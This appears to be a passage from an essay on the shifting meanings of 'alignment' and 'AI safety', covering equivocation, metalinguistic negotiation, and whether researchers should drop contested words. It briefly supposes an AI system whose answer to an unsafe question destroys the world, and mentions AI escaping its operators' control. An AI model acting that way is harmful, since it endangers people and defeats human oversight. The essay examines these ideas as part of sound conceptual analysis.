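A clearer definition can expose a bad argument. Suppose someone reasons that companies know how to align their models, that aligned AI leads to good outcomes, and that companies therefore know how to get good outcomes from AI. The first premise is plausible only for alignment₁, and the second is true by definition only for alignment₂. Adding the subscripts makes it clear that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises use "align" in different senses.

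Separate names also let people work on two problems separately, if the problems can be separated. Dai tested that condition with an imaginary system in which an accurate imitation of a human who wants to help puts questions to an extremely intelligent machine. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, and the machine's attempt to answer it destroys the world.

Dai asked whether this was a failure of motivation or of competence. Shah first said competence, because the imitation meant well. When Dai asked about the system as a whole, Shah said the distinction wasn't a good way to think about it, though if he had to choose he would say motivation. Christiano was willing to apply his definition to the whole system, which he said was not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions. All three understood the narrow sense, but they still didn't share an answer about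 a difficult case.

A redefinition does the least to settle a dispute when people want the benefits that come with the name. People who lose the old word have a reason to claim the new one as soon as it brings similar benefits, or to attack it if it doesn't. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger recalls a researcher telling him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. Researchers had evidently changed which word sounded respectable, but some still wanted to distance themselves from people worried about extinction.

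### Keep arguing or drop the word?

When people stop using a word that appears in a law or a budget, those who keep using it decide what it means. Opponents of waterboarding could have avoided the word "torture" and described what interrogators did. Their description would have been clear, but the laws against torture would still have covered only what officials were willing to call torture. For the same reason, researchers who care what a government's "AI safety" programme funds can't ignore the phrase.

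Plunkett and Sundell also think that people underrate metalinguistic negotiation as a way to do conceptual engineering. It suits small groups, such as a couple deciding what they mean by "walkable" while looking for a house, or philosophers at a conference trying to use a technical phrase consistently. It may also help with larger changes, because a speaker can address thousands of listeners at once. These are reasons to try it, but they don't show how often it works.

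Chalmers has a good argument for dropping a contested word when the subject is not language itself. Once people agree about what alignment₁ and alignment₂ are like and how valuable each is, learning which is "really" alignment would tell them nothing more about AI. He recommends asking what role they want something to play, then looking for whatever can play it. Different things may suit different roles, so people don't have to agree on which one is alignment. For example, a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it will harm anyone, while a researcher studying deception needs to know what the model is trying to do.

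Dropping the word "alignment" also makes it harder to disguise a disagreement about money as one about definitions. Arguing without it takes more effort, as Yudkowsky admits, because people have to work out what they think. But AI researchers have plenty of other words, so they lose little by giving this one up during an argument.

The case for dropping the word seems stronger in research papers and technical discussions. Legislators and funders often need a name, but they can put a description next to it. A funder could offer grants for "AI safety, meaning work to stop AI systems from escaping their operators' control". People who study biased hiring software might still object, but they would have to argue that their own work deserved the money more.
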